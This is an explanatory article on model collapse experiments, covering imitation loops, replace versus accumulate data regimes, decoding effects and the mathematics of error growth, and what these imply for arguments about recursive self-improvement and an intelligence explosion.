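# What model collapse experiments imply for self-improving AI training loops

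## What is the argument from model collapse against self-improving AI?

Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality or diversity in AI models trained over several rounds on the output of earlier models. Experiments published in 2023 and 2024 showed the effect in language models and image generators. Several writers have since argued that if a model decays when it learns from its own output, no AI can teach itself to reach superhuman ability, and the "intelligence explosion" that some researchers expect will not come from such a loop. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) presents a popular version of this argument, in which the most likely outcome is collapse rather than superintelligence. Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) states the argument mathematically, and its February version calls training on self-generated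 data "a pathway to self-destruction".

The argument is short, but it relies on a few ideas from machine learning and on the word "self-improvement", which people use for quite different activities.

### How a model learns from samples

A generative model is a program that produces new items, such as sentences or pictures, that resemble its training data. The training data comes from a distribution, which is all the items that could occur, each with its probability. Nobody can write down the distribution of English text, so developers use a very large sample from it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model gives high probability to the items in the sample.

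A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every candidate next token. The probability of a whole passage $x$ with $L$ tokens is the product of these steps:

$$Q(x) = Q(x_1)\cdot Q(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots Q(x_L \mid x_1,\dots,x_{L-1})$$

Training lowers the average of $-\log Q(x)$ over the sample. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, that average reaches its minimum when $Q$ equals $P$, the distribution the data came from. Image generators use different methods, but as Zenil points out, the aim is again to bring $Q$ as close as possible to $P$. This objective measures only how well $Q$ matches the training data, whatever that data is, and not whether the model's output is true or useful.

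The tails of a distribution are its rare items, and a finite sample easily misses them. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a particular disease. A random sample of 10,000 documents will contain no mention of it about 37% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time.

Suppose the model now writes a new collection of documents, and a second model is trained from scratch on that collection alone. The second model learns only from a finite sample of $Q$, and never from $P$. If the disease is missing from the sample, the second model has nothing to learn it from, and neither does a third model trained on the second model's output. Neural networks generalise from their data and do not copy frequencies this mechanically, which is one reason the question needs experiments as well as arithmetic.

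A generation is one round in which a model learns and then produces data for the next model. Synthetic data is data produced by a model. Real data is data that did not come from the models in the loop, usually because people wrote or recorded it. Whoever runs the loop also decides what to do with older data. The replace regime discards it and trains each generation only on the newest synthetic data. The accumulate regime trains each generation on the original real data plus all the synthetic data made so far.

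### Why anyone would want such a loop

The idea of a self-improving machine is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could then do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones but declined to predict how, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

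In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage at length and stressed the speed of the process, with each more intelligent entity arriving after a shorter wait than the last. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by that process.

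The passage from Good that Vinge quotes is about design and doesn't mention training data. Model collapse is relevant because of how developers build AI today. Much of the progress in language models has come from training larger models on more text, and the supply of text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. If the trends of the time continued, they expected models to use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval). A developer who trains a fairly small model on a very large amount of text, to make it cheap to run, would use up the stock sooner.

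Repeating the same text in training helps only up to a point. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, cite earlier work finding that the gains faded after about four passes over the same corpus. They estimate that the next step in scale needs roughly 100 times the computing power and ten times the data, so the available text would cover only about a tenth of what a model of that size could usefully train on.

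A model, by contrast, can write as much text as its owner will pay for. According to Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, human documents rewritten by a language model are now a standard part of the text on which developers train new models. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, then had it rewrite that text as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical expositions. They then trained a new model of the same size with the rewrites in its training data. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters (weights), the new model predicted unseen text better than the best model they could get from the human text alone.

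Yu and Xiong reached a similar result with a different method. They rewarded the rewriting model for staying faithful to its source and for covering what the model in training had not yet learned. Their method got 3.4 to 5.2 times as much value from a small corpus as simple repetition did, measured by the amount of fresh human text that would have given the same performance. They take this to mean that developers underuse human text and have not exhausted it. They also warn that unconstrained generation can lead to collapse. In both projects, every synthetic document restates a human one, so neither involves a model training only on its own output.

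### The objection

Put as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a model on its own output degrades it.
2. A self-improving AI would depend on training on its own output.
3. Nothing else in the loop prevents the decay.

Therefore self-improvement loops decay, and no intelligence explosion can come from one.

Part of the argument's appeal is that it requires no forecast, whereas most disputes about an intelligence explosion depend on guesses about how hard the remaining research problems are or how much computing power there will be. The obstacle would be in the training loop itself, and a larger budget might only speed up the decay. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents collapse as a bottleneck separate from the other problems of self-improving systems. In its account, the loss of information in the training data would affect even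 a system that perfectly understood its own workings.

In the premise about degradation, "degrades" can mean several things. A model might lose rare items while its average performance holds up, or it might break down and produce nonsense. The objection works only if the damage reaches the abilities that matter for building the next system. A model that has lost some obscure surnames has collapsed in one respect, but if it writes better programs than its predecessor, it has improved in the respect that matters most for Good's argument.

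The shortage of human text is a practical reason to expect that self-improving AI would depend on model-generated text. Zenil adds a reason of principle, which is that stories of a technological singularity imagine systems that need less and less input from people or anything else outside them. An opponent can answer that existing human text remains available after models start to write, and that an AI could also improve its successor in ways other than supplying its training text.

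Popular versions of the argument tend to pass over an important premise, that nothing else prevents the decay. This premise concerns external signals, meaning information about what is true or better that does not come from the model itself. Examples include fresh human writing, the result of an experiment, and the verdict of a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules. A closed loop has no external signal, so the data, targets and judgements all come from the model. Hackaday holds that models need a constant supply of human-generated data to avoid collapse, which would make people the only source of external signals. Zenil's definition is wider and includes feedback from an environment, simulator outcomes, and outputs that an independent checker has approved.

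A reader commenting on the Hackaday article objected that no developer trains a model on its raw output alone, and that when a training run goes wrong, the developer deletes the failed model and restores the previous version. This challenges the claim that nothing stops the decay, because a developer who can recognize and discard a worse model has added a check to the loop. It is less clear whether such a check would survive in a loop without people, or whether it would detect the loss of rare items that no test covers.

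### Three loops under one name

Researchers use "self-improvement" loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found the term applied to models that revise their own drafts, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Draft revision falls outside the argument from model collapse because it usually leaves the model's weights unchanged and passes nothing to a successor. The other loops differ in what one system passes to the next.

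In an imitation loop, a model produces samples and its successor learns to reproduce them, with no step that filters out bad samples. The original collapse experiments used this set-up, and it fits the objection most closely. Researchers also know the most about this loop, because they can run it for many generations with small models and analyse simple versions of it mathematically.

In a checked loop, the model attempts many tasks, some procedure discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in one attempt out of twenty, so 95% of its raw output is wrong. If a reliable set of tests removes every failure, the next round of training uses only correct programs, and the training data is better than the model's typical output. An imitation loop has no step that removes failures. Both loops count as self-training, which means training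 a model on data it generated itself, with or without selection.

A verifier is the procedure that accepts or rejects items. An exact verifier applies fixed rules, as a proof checker does, while a learned judge is itself a model and can make the same kinds of errors as other models. (Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for procedures with a guarantee of soundness.) Many experiments have studied loops with verifiers, but their coverage is uneven. Chen and colleagues report that self-training works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it cannot.

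In a research loop, the AI develops the next system by proposing ideas, writing the training code, running experiments and reading the results. The successor gets a better method or design, but its training text could in principle be written entirely by humans. This loop is the closest to Good's machine that designs machines, and it is what AI companies mostly mean by recursive self-improvement, though they do not agree on a definition. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some of them count any contribution by AI to model improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process.

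Parts of the research loop already exist. ABC News reported in September 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's model, was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places "closing the loop", the stage at which AI agents could build and train models themselves, at an unspecified future date. Evidence on this loop is the most limited, partly because outsiders can see only what the companies choose to publish, as Chen and colleagues note.

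That survey also uses "closed loop" in a different sense, for any system that generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. A model that trains unattended on proofs approved by a proof checker would be closed in that sense, but not in the sense that matters for collapse, because the checker supplies an external signal. Real projects also combine the loops. An AI that runs research at a company may well train its successor partly on synthetic text, and it may check only some of that text.

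Experiments on repeated training and measurements of the large language models now in use test whether training on its own output degrades a model. Studies of AI systems that do AI research bear on whether self-improvement depends on such training at all. Retained human data, filters, exact checkers or models that grade themselves might prevent the decay, and Zenil's mathematics concerns what happens as every external signal fades.

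## What did the original collapse experiments do, and why did the models decay?

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "model collapse" in May 2023. It reported imitation-loop experiments in which three kinds of model were trained on the output of their predecessors, and all three got worse. *Nature* published a revised version a year later as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

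### The language-model experiment

The language model was OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters that Meta had already trained on a large general corpus. The researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on a smaller dataset, a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2.

The researchers cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens. After fine-tuning on the real text, the model took each block as a prompt and wrote the next 64 tokens. The researchers then trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. They continued this process for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

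The prompts came from the real articles in every generation, so human text still influenced what each model wrote about, even in the run that kept no original training data. The researchers also used real validation text to choose the base model for later generations. They say collapse could be more pronounced in practice, without that real text.

Shumailov and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average $-\log Q$ per token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on WikiText-2 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. For the run that discarded the original data, they report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The phrase makes sense as a rise of 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and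 62, because the scores they plot climb towards 60 and a final score of 28 would be better than the starting score of 34. The last models were much worse than the first fine-tuned model but still far better than OPT-125m before fine-tuning.

In a second run, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data. The damage was minor, and the published chart's scale ends at about 42. This run also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the two runs differed in more than the retained text.

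In the paper's sample text, the prompt is a passage about who designed medieval English church towers. The first model continues writing about architecture but misdates an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. By generation 5, the continuation has turned into a long list of languages. In generation 9, it is a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Some of that may come from the decoding method, which turns a model's probabilities into tokens. Pure sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability. The experiments instead used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (here five) and returns the one with the highest overall probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) had already found that beam search produces degenerate text even from one of the best models of its time. To test whether repetition alone was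 to blame, Shumailov and colleagues ran a version with a penalty on repeated phrases. The models did even worse, with perplexity roughly double the original. So repetition is not the whole cause, but the penalty distorts the text in its own way, and the test doesn't show how the loop would behave under a more ordinary decoding method.

### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, the model starts to lose the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original data, often with very little variation.

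Their simplest example of the late stage uses a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes data as a few overlapping bell curves. The data formed two groups of points, and each generation drew 1,000 new points from the fitted curves. The first fit was good, but by generation 50 the fitted shapes no longer matched the original groups, and by generation 2,000 they had shrunk almost to a single point.

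The third kind of model was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images into short lists of numbers and can build new images from those lists. The researchers trained it on handwritten digits. After 20 generations, its images looked like a blend of all the digits. When the researchers fed later generations' images back into the original network, it placed them ever closer to the centre of its range, where the most typical images lie.

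The 2023 version states that fine-tuned language models showed only early signs of collapse, unlike models trained from scratch. When the researchers scored each generation's output with the first model, a growing share was text to which the first model assigned high probability, as one would expect if the tails were disappearing. The share of sequences that the first model would never have produced also grew, so the later models were acquiring false rare items as well as losing real ones.

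Other researchers define "collapse" differently. *Position* (2025), a critique based on a hand count of 28 papers, found at least eight definitions, some of them very strict. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, define "total collapse" as the point where a model gives all its probability to a single token. A proof that total collapse is certain in the long run is therefore weak evidence about a model's state after five generations.

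### Three loops with image generators

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a new image generator from scratch in each generation. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They mainly used StyleGAN2, trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits.

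The experiments measured image quality by precision, the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones. They measured diversity by recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of what the generator produces. A third score measured the overall distance between the generated and real images.

They also varied how they drew images from each model, using a setting called sampling bias, written $\lambda$, that runs from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the images are a faithful sample of what the model has learned. Lower values produce images closer to the most typical ones, which look better but vary less. People who publish generated images often do something similar, either with a setting like this or by picking the best results by hand.

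In the fully synthetic loop, each generation trained only on its predecessor's images. With faithful sampling, quality and diversity both fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger with every generation, and by generation 10 the digits were illegible. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, the images stayed sharp, but diversity fell faster than with faithful sampling. By the end, the digit generator was close to producing only one version of each digit. With both sampling settings, the overall distance from the real images grew.

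In the fixed-real-data loop, every generation's training data included the whole original dataset. The face generators still lost quality and diversity over the six generations tested, though more slowly. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed stock of real data delays the decay but cannot prevent it. Later researchers studying the accumulate regime dispute this.

The fresh-data loop gave each generation new real images alongside synthetic ones from the previous model. The models stopped decaying and settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on $\lambda$. A poor first model did not change that level. In simulations with Gaussian distributions, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the result because it carried information from real samples used to train earlier generations. Beyond a certain amount, synthetic data made the result worse,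 and that limit was lower when the sampling was more biased.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the decay to three sources of error, which can add up from one generation of models to the next.

"The Curse of Recursion" attributes the decay mainly to error from finite sampling, which lets rare items drop out of the data. With unlimited samples, this error would disappear.

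A limited model family causes a different kind of error. Suppose the data form two separate clusters and the model can only fit a single bell curve. The best fit puts its peak between the clusters, where there may be no data, and more samples won't help. On its own, this error occurs only in the first model, because the second is trained on data from a single bell curve, which it can fit perfectly.

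The third source of error, which the 2023 version did not yet list separately, is imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match it, the training procedure may not find the right settings. The usual training algorithms are biased towards some solutions over others, and that bias can recur in every generation.

A more flexible model is not necessarily safer, because the flexibility that can help it fit the true distribution can also make it fit the random quirks of a particular sample more closely and pass them on to the next model.

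### How quickly does resampling lose information?

The effect of finite sampling is easy to calculate if we ignore the other errors. If a learner only copies frequencies, its new model gives each item the share it had in the sample of $N$ items the learner received. Biologists call this process genetic drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages even though nothing selects against them.

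Let $D$ be the diversity of a model that gives item $i$ the probability $p_i$:

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

This is the chance that two items drawn at random from the model are different. Now draw two items from the new model. Each is a copy of one of the $N$ training samples. With probability $1/N$, both are copies of the same sample, so they are identical. Otherwise they go back to two separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability $D_t$. The expected diversity of the next generation is therefore

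$$E[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) D_t$$

and after $t$ generations it is $(1 - 1/N)^t$ times the starting value. Seddik and colleagues prove this formula for a simplified language model. With 100 samples per generation, expected diversity halves after about 69 generations. With a million samples, halving takes about 693,000.

Rare items can disappear much sooner. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance that a word of frequency $p$ is missing from a batch of $M$ tokens as $(1-p)^M$. For an item with probability 1/1000 and a sample of 1,000, that is 37%, as with the rare disease in the earlier example. A loop can therefore lose more than a third of its one-in-a-thousand items in one generation while overall diversity falls by just 0.1%, which makes early collapse easy to miss.

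A rare item's expected frequency stays the same in this process, because the items that survive the first round have a somewhat larger share on average, which offsets the losses. But an item that drops to zero can't come back. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 84% of the items that started at one in a thousand are gone after ten generations. Eventually a single item remains, and Seddik and colleagues show that a given token's chance of being that item equals its original frequency.

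How long this takes depends on how common an item was at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a word that occurs $c$ times in the original corpus survives $k$ generations with probability at least $1 - e^{-c/k}$. A word that occurs 1,000 times therefore has at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disappearing within 100 generations.

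They find a similar rule for bell curves, whose spread shrinks to almost nothing after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the variance still shrinks over many rounds because equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The Gaussian mixture described above shrank on about this timescale, with 1,000 samples and almost no spread left by generation 2,000.

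A language model learns which tokens follow each context, so the relevant $N$ is the number of samples for that context, as Seddik and colleagues point out. If a phrase occurs only 20 times in a corpus, the diversity of what follows it halves in about 14 generations, however large the rest of the corpus is. Riis studied this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two, fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. As rare word combinations vanished, the model had to rely on shorter contexts, and its prose became more generic. Individual words often survived longer than the phrases. A neural network shares what it learns between similar contexts, so an estimate based on the count for an exact phrase probably overstates how much diversity the network loses.

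Even so, resampling alone is too slow to explain what happened to the image generators. With 60,000 images per generation, the formula predicts that less than 0.02% of diversity would be lost in ten generations, but the digits were illegible by then. The comparison is rough, because a network has to estimate far more from its sample than a table of frequencies does. Still, the gap is so large that something about how the networks learn must have made the losses worse.

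Gilestro measured how much trained networks differ from the frequency-copying learner. Small networks that generate sequences spread some probability over items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than resampling predicts but retained spurious items. But an image autoencoder concentrated on its most common outputs, so it collapsed faster. Trained only on its own images, it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

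### Biased sampling

Sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows. A preference for typical output doesn't, because it acts on the whole distribution in every generation.

In the bell-curve version of the image loop, Alemohammad and colleagues implement the bias by multiplying the variance by $\lambda$ each time they sample. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the variance halves about every two generations, even with unlimited data.

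The equivalent for language models is temperature, a setting $T$ that raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Values below 1 favour likely tokens. Suppose a model chooses between two words, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and every generation samples at $T = 0.9$. If each new model learns its predecessor's output perfectly, the rarer word falls to 8% after one generation, 2.4% after five and 0.2% after ten, even though neither word is ever missing from a sample.

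*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) tested how much the decoding method affects collapse. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2, on WikiText-2 and ran the loop for nine synthetic generations with each of six decoding methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the 50 most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the probability. The diversity score in the table is lower for more repetitive text, and human text scores 88.8.

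| Decoding method | GPT-2 perplexity, first to last | SmolLM2 perplexity, first to last | GPT-2 diversity score, first to last | SmolLM2 diversity score, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 to 82.7 | 13.4 to 90.2 | 1.0 to 0.7 | 7.0 to 3.0 |
| Beam search | 29.3 to 78.1 | 13.4 to 88.9 | 16.8 to 10.9 | 6.8 to 2.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 to 44.6 | 13.4 to 23.7 | 87.8 to 25.1 | 83.0 to 24.4 |
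| Nucleus | 29.3 to 49.0 | 13.4 to 21.8 | 92.3 to 86.7 | 87.4 to 47.4 |
| Top-k | 29.3 to 48.4 | 13.4 to 19.0 | 84.6 to 70.2 | 82.6 to 57.4 |
| Pure sampling | 29.3 to 58.6 | 13.4 to 14.8 | 94.9 to 99.8 | 90.8 to 91.6 |

How severely SmolLM2 collapsed depended on the decoding method. Its perplexity rose by more than 75 points with beam search, but by only 1.4 with pure sampling. A temperature of 0.9, which seems a mild setting, reduced both models' diversity scores by about 70%.

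Pure sampling kept GPT-2's text varied, but the model's perplexity ended up worse than with temperature, top-k or nucleus sampling, and its text no longer resembled human writing. A likely reason is that GPT-2 gives too much probability to tokens that make no sense in context. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* found that pure sampling from models of that period produced incoherent text. Pure sampling passes these mistakes on to the next generation, whereas the other methods remove many of them, along with some rare tokens that do make sense. So pure sampling protects a training loop only if the model is already good.

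The jackrabbit output, the most quoted evidence of collapse in a language model, was generated with beam search, which would speed up the decay. Drayson and colleagues dropped beam search and greedy decoding from their later experiments because the collapse these methods caused was unrealistic. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search.

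### What the designs have in common

The original experiments showed that a model trained only to imitate its predecessor's output drifts away from the original data and loses rare items first. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) still credits the early work with showing that such loops erode the tails of the distribution and push simple systems towards states they cannot leave. There is therefore good evidence that training on its own output degrades a model in an imitation loop.

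The experiments' designs also limit how far the results generalize. The models were small even for their time. The text models had 125 million parameters, and the image models worked with low-resolution pictures. Most of the neural-network runs lasted ten generations or fewer, and the runs of 2,000 generations used simple statistical models. In the main runs, each generation's data replaced most or all of the earlier data. A critic's notes, *shumailov nature 2024 comments*, argue that developers in practice neither replace their data this way nor keep the dataset at a fixed size.

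The loops also did not filter output for correctness, so a claim that an 18th-century church dates from the late 19th century could enter the next model's training data just as an accurate one could. Where the sampling favoured some outputs over others, it favoured the more probable ones, which were not necessarily true.

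## Does collapse stop when the original data is kept?

Developers' training collections tend to grow, unlike those in most of the original experiments. Meta trained its first Llama language model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, and the newer collections presumably held more human and more machine-written text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) cite this growth as a reason to compare accumulating data with replacing it at each generation. They define model collapse as error that keeps getting notably worse from one generation to the next, so a loop avoids collapse if its error stays below some fixed limit.

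### Language models trained from scratch

The main experiment used TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Very small models can learn to write coherent stories from it, so it was practical to pretrain a new model in every generation, whereas Shumailov and colleagues had fine-tuned an existing one. The researchers used a GPT-2 design with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 designs with 12, 42 and 125 million. Each model trained for one pass over its data and then generated a new collection the same size as TinyStories. The researchers ran the loop under both the replace and accumulate regimes.

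GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so none of the models in the experiment learned from human writing. The stories count as real data only because they came from outside the training loop.

The table shows each model's loss on stories held back from training. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The models sampled at temperature 1.0 except where the table gives 0.3.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, growing synthetic data | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
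|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| The same, three passes over the data | 1.99 | 1.87 | – | 2.62 | – |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | – | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | – | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 | – |

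Models got worse in every replace run and slightly better in every accumulate run. GPT-2's perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 over ten generations of replacement. At temperature 0.3, perplexity under replacement reached roughly 19,000, while the accumulate run at the same temperature was barely affected. By generation 8 of its replace run, the largest Llama model was producing words like "possibilitant".

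An accumulate run also trains on more data, which might explain the difference by itself. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which all the training data came from the newest model, but the dataset grew as fast as the accumulated one. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than when the data was replaced without growing. In both rows that include the control, the extra volume accounts for about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating, and keeping the old data accounts for the rest.

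The loss in the accumulate runs may have fallen because of extra training rather than self-improvement. Each generation made one pass over a larger dataset, so it trained for more steps, and these models had not finished learning from the original stories. The rows for the smaller dataset make this plausible. Three rounds of added synthetic stories lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while three passes over the original stories lowered it to 1.99.

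These runs were short, and the table's losses for the accumulate condition stop at generation 4. The runs also used stories for small children, which contain few rare items for a model to lose.

### Molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional shapes for molecules. They started from 40,000 shapes of drug molecules and ran eight generations. The loss stayed roughly level when synthetic shapes were added to the earlier data, but when they replaced it, the loss jumped with the first model trained on them and then changed little.

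In the third test, the researchers trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, and each model generated 163,000 new faces for the next. By the end of the replace runs, the models generated only a single type of face. The accumulate runs did much better, but their error still rose slowly. Their faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. When the researchers gave an accumulate-trained model a real photograph to compress and rebuild, it reproduced glasses and hats well. So the model could still represent the rare features but had almost stopped generating them, even though the original photographs were in its training data every time.

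Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded from their face generators that a fixed stock of real data only delays the decay. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same published chart as showing the error levelling off at a fairly low value. Six generations are too few to settle which reading is right. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, since Alemohammad and colleagues count any growing distance from the real data as a disorder, even if it never passes a fixed limit.

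### Why the error stays bounded

Experiments with a few generations can't show what happens after a thousand, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. They built on work by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe, who had analysed the replace regime.

The model is linear regression. Each example has $d$ input numbers $x$ and an output

$$y = x\cdot w^* + \varepsilon$$

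where $w^*$ is the true list of coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The learner sees $T$ examples and estimates $w^*$ by least squares. Put the inputs in a matrix $X$ and write $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$, which is the matrix that turns a list of outputs into estimated coefficients. It has the convenient property that $AX$ is the identity matrix.

In round 1 the outputs are real, $Y_1 = Xw^* + E_1$, where $E_1$ is the list of noise terms. The estimate is

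$$\hat w_1 = AY_1 = w^* + AE_1$$

so the model is wrong only because of the noise. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and $T$ is at least $d+2$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$. It grows with the noise and the number of coefficients and shrinks as the sample gets larger.

The model now produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise: $Y_2 = X\hat w_1 + E_2$. In the replace regime, the next model sees nothing else, and its estimate is $\hat w_2 = \hat w_1 + AE_2$. Each round adds a full helping of noise to the one before. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up, and after $n$ rounds the error is

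$$\text{Error}_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

In the accumulate regime, round $n$ has $n$ batches of outputs for the same inputs, and least squares gives the average of the estimates from the separate batches. The first $n-1$ batches average to the previous model, $\hat w_{n-1}$. The newest batch on its own would give $\hat w_{n-1} + AE_n$. Therefore

$$\hat w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\hat w_{n-1} + AE_n\right) = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}AE_n$$

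New noise reaches the model only in proportion to the newest batch's share of the data, which is $1/n$. Squared error depends on the square of that share, so noise from round $i$ adds $1/i^2$ as much error as noise from round 1. The total is

$$\text{Error}_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

because the infinite sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645.

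The growing but purely synthetic dataset falls between the two. Round $i$ has $i$ times as much data, so its noise adds $1/i$ of the first model's error. After $n$ rounds, the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ grows roughly like $\log n$, slowly but without limit. The next table gives the error in each regime as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Replace | Growing synthetic data | Accumulate | Real share under accumulation |
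|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.635 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.644 | 0.1% |

The error stays bounded even though the real share of the data falls toward zero as $1/n$. This counts against arguments that a loop must decay once its share of outside data vanishes. The calculation gives every example the same weight, so the developer doesn't need to know which examples are real.

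Keeping old data, whether real or synthetic, protects the loop here. Suppose the developer deletes the real examples after round 1 but keeps every synthetic batch from then on. By the same algebra, the error levels off at $1 + \pi^2/6$ (about 2.65) times the first model's error. The oldest synthetic batch replaces the real data as the anchor, with one extra round of noise.

A purely synthetic dataset can also limit the error if it grows fast enough. If round $i$ uses $i^2$ times the original amount of data, the noise again contributes $1/i^2$, but round 100 then needs 10,000 times the original amount, compared with 100 times under accumulation. Growth that controls the noise may not be enough if each estimate also has a small systematic error. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the estimate drifts away from the truth when the data grows in proportion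 to $i^{1.5}$, which would be enough to control noise alone, but not when it grows faster than $i^2$.

### Does the bound hold for other models?

Linear regression is much simpler than a language model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the same bound to exponential families, a large class of standard statistical models that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions and logistic regression. With large samples, the error in all of these models, as in linear regression, grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaces the old, and never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ times the original error when data accumulates. A model from any generation of an accumulate loop is therefore about as accurate as one trained on at least 60% of the original real data.

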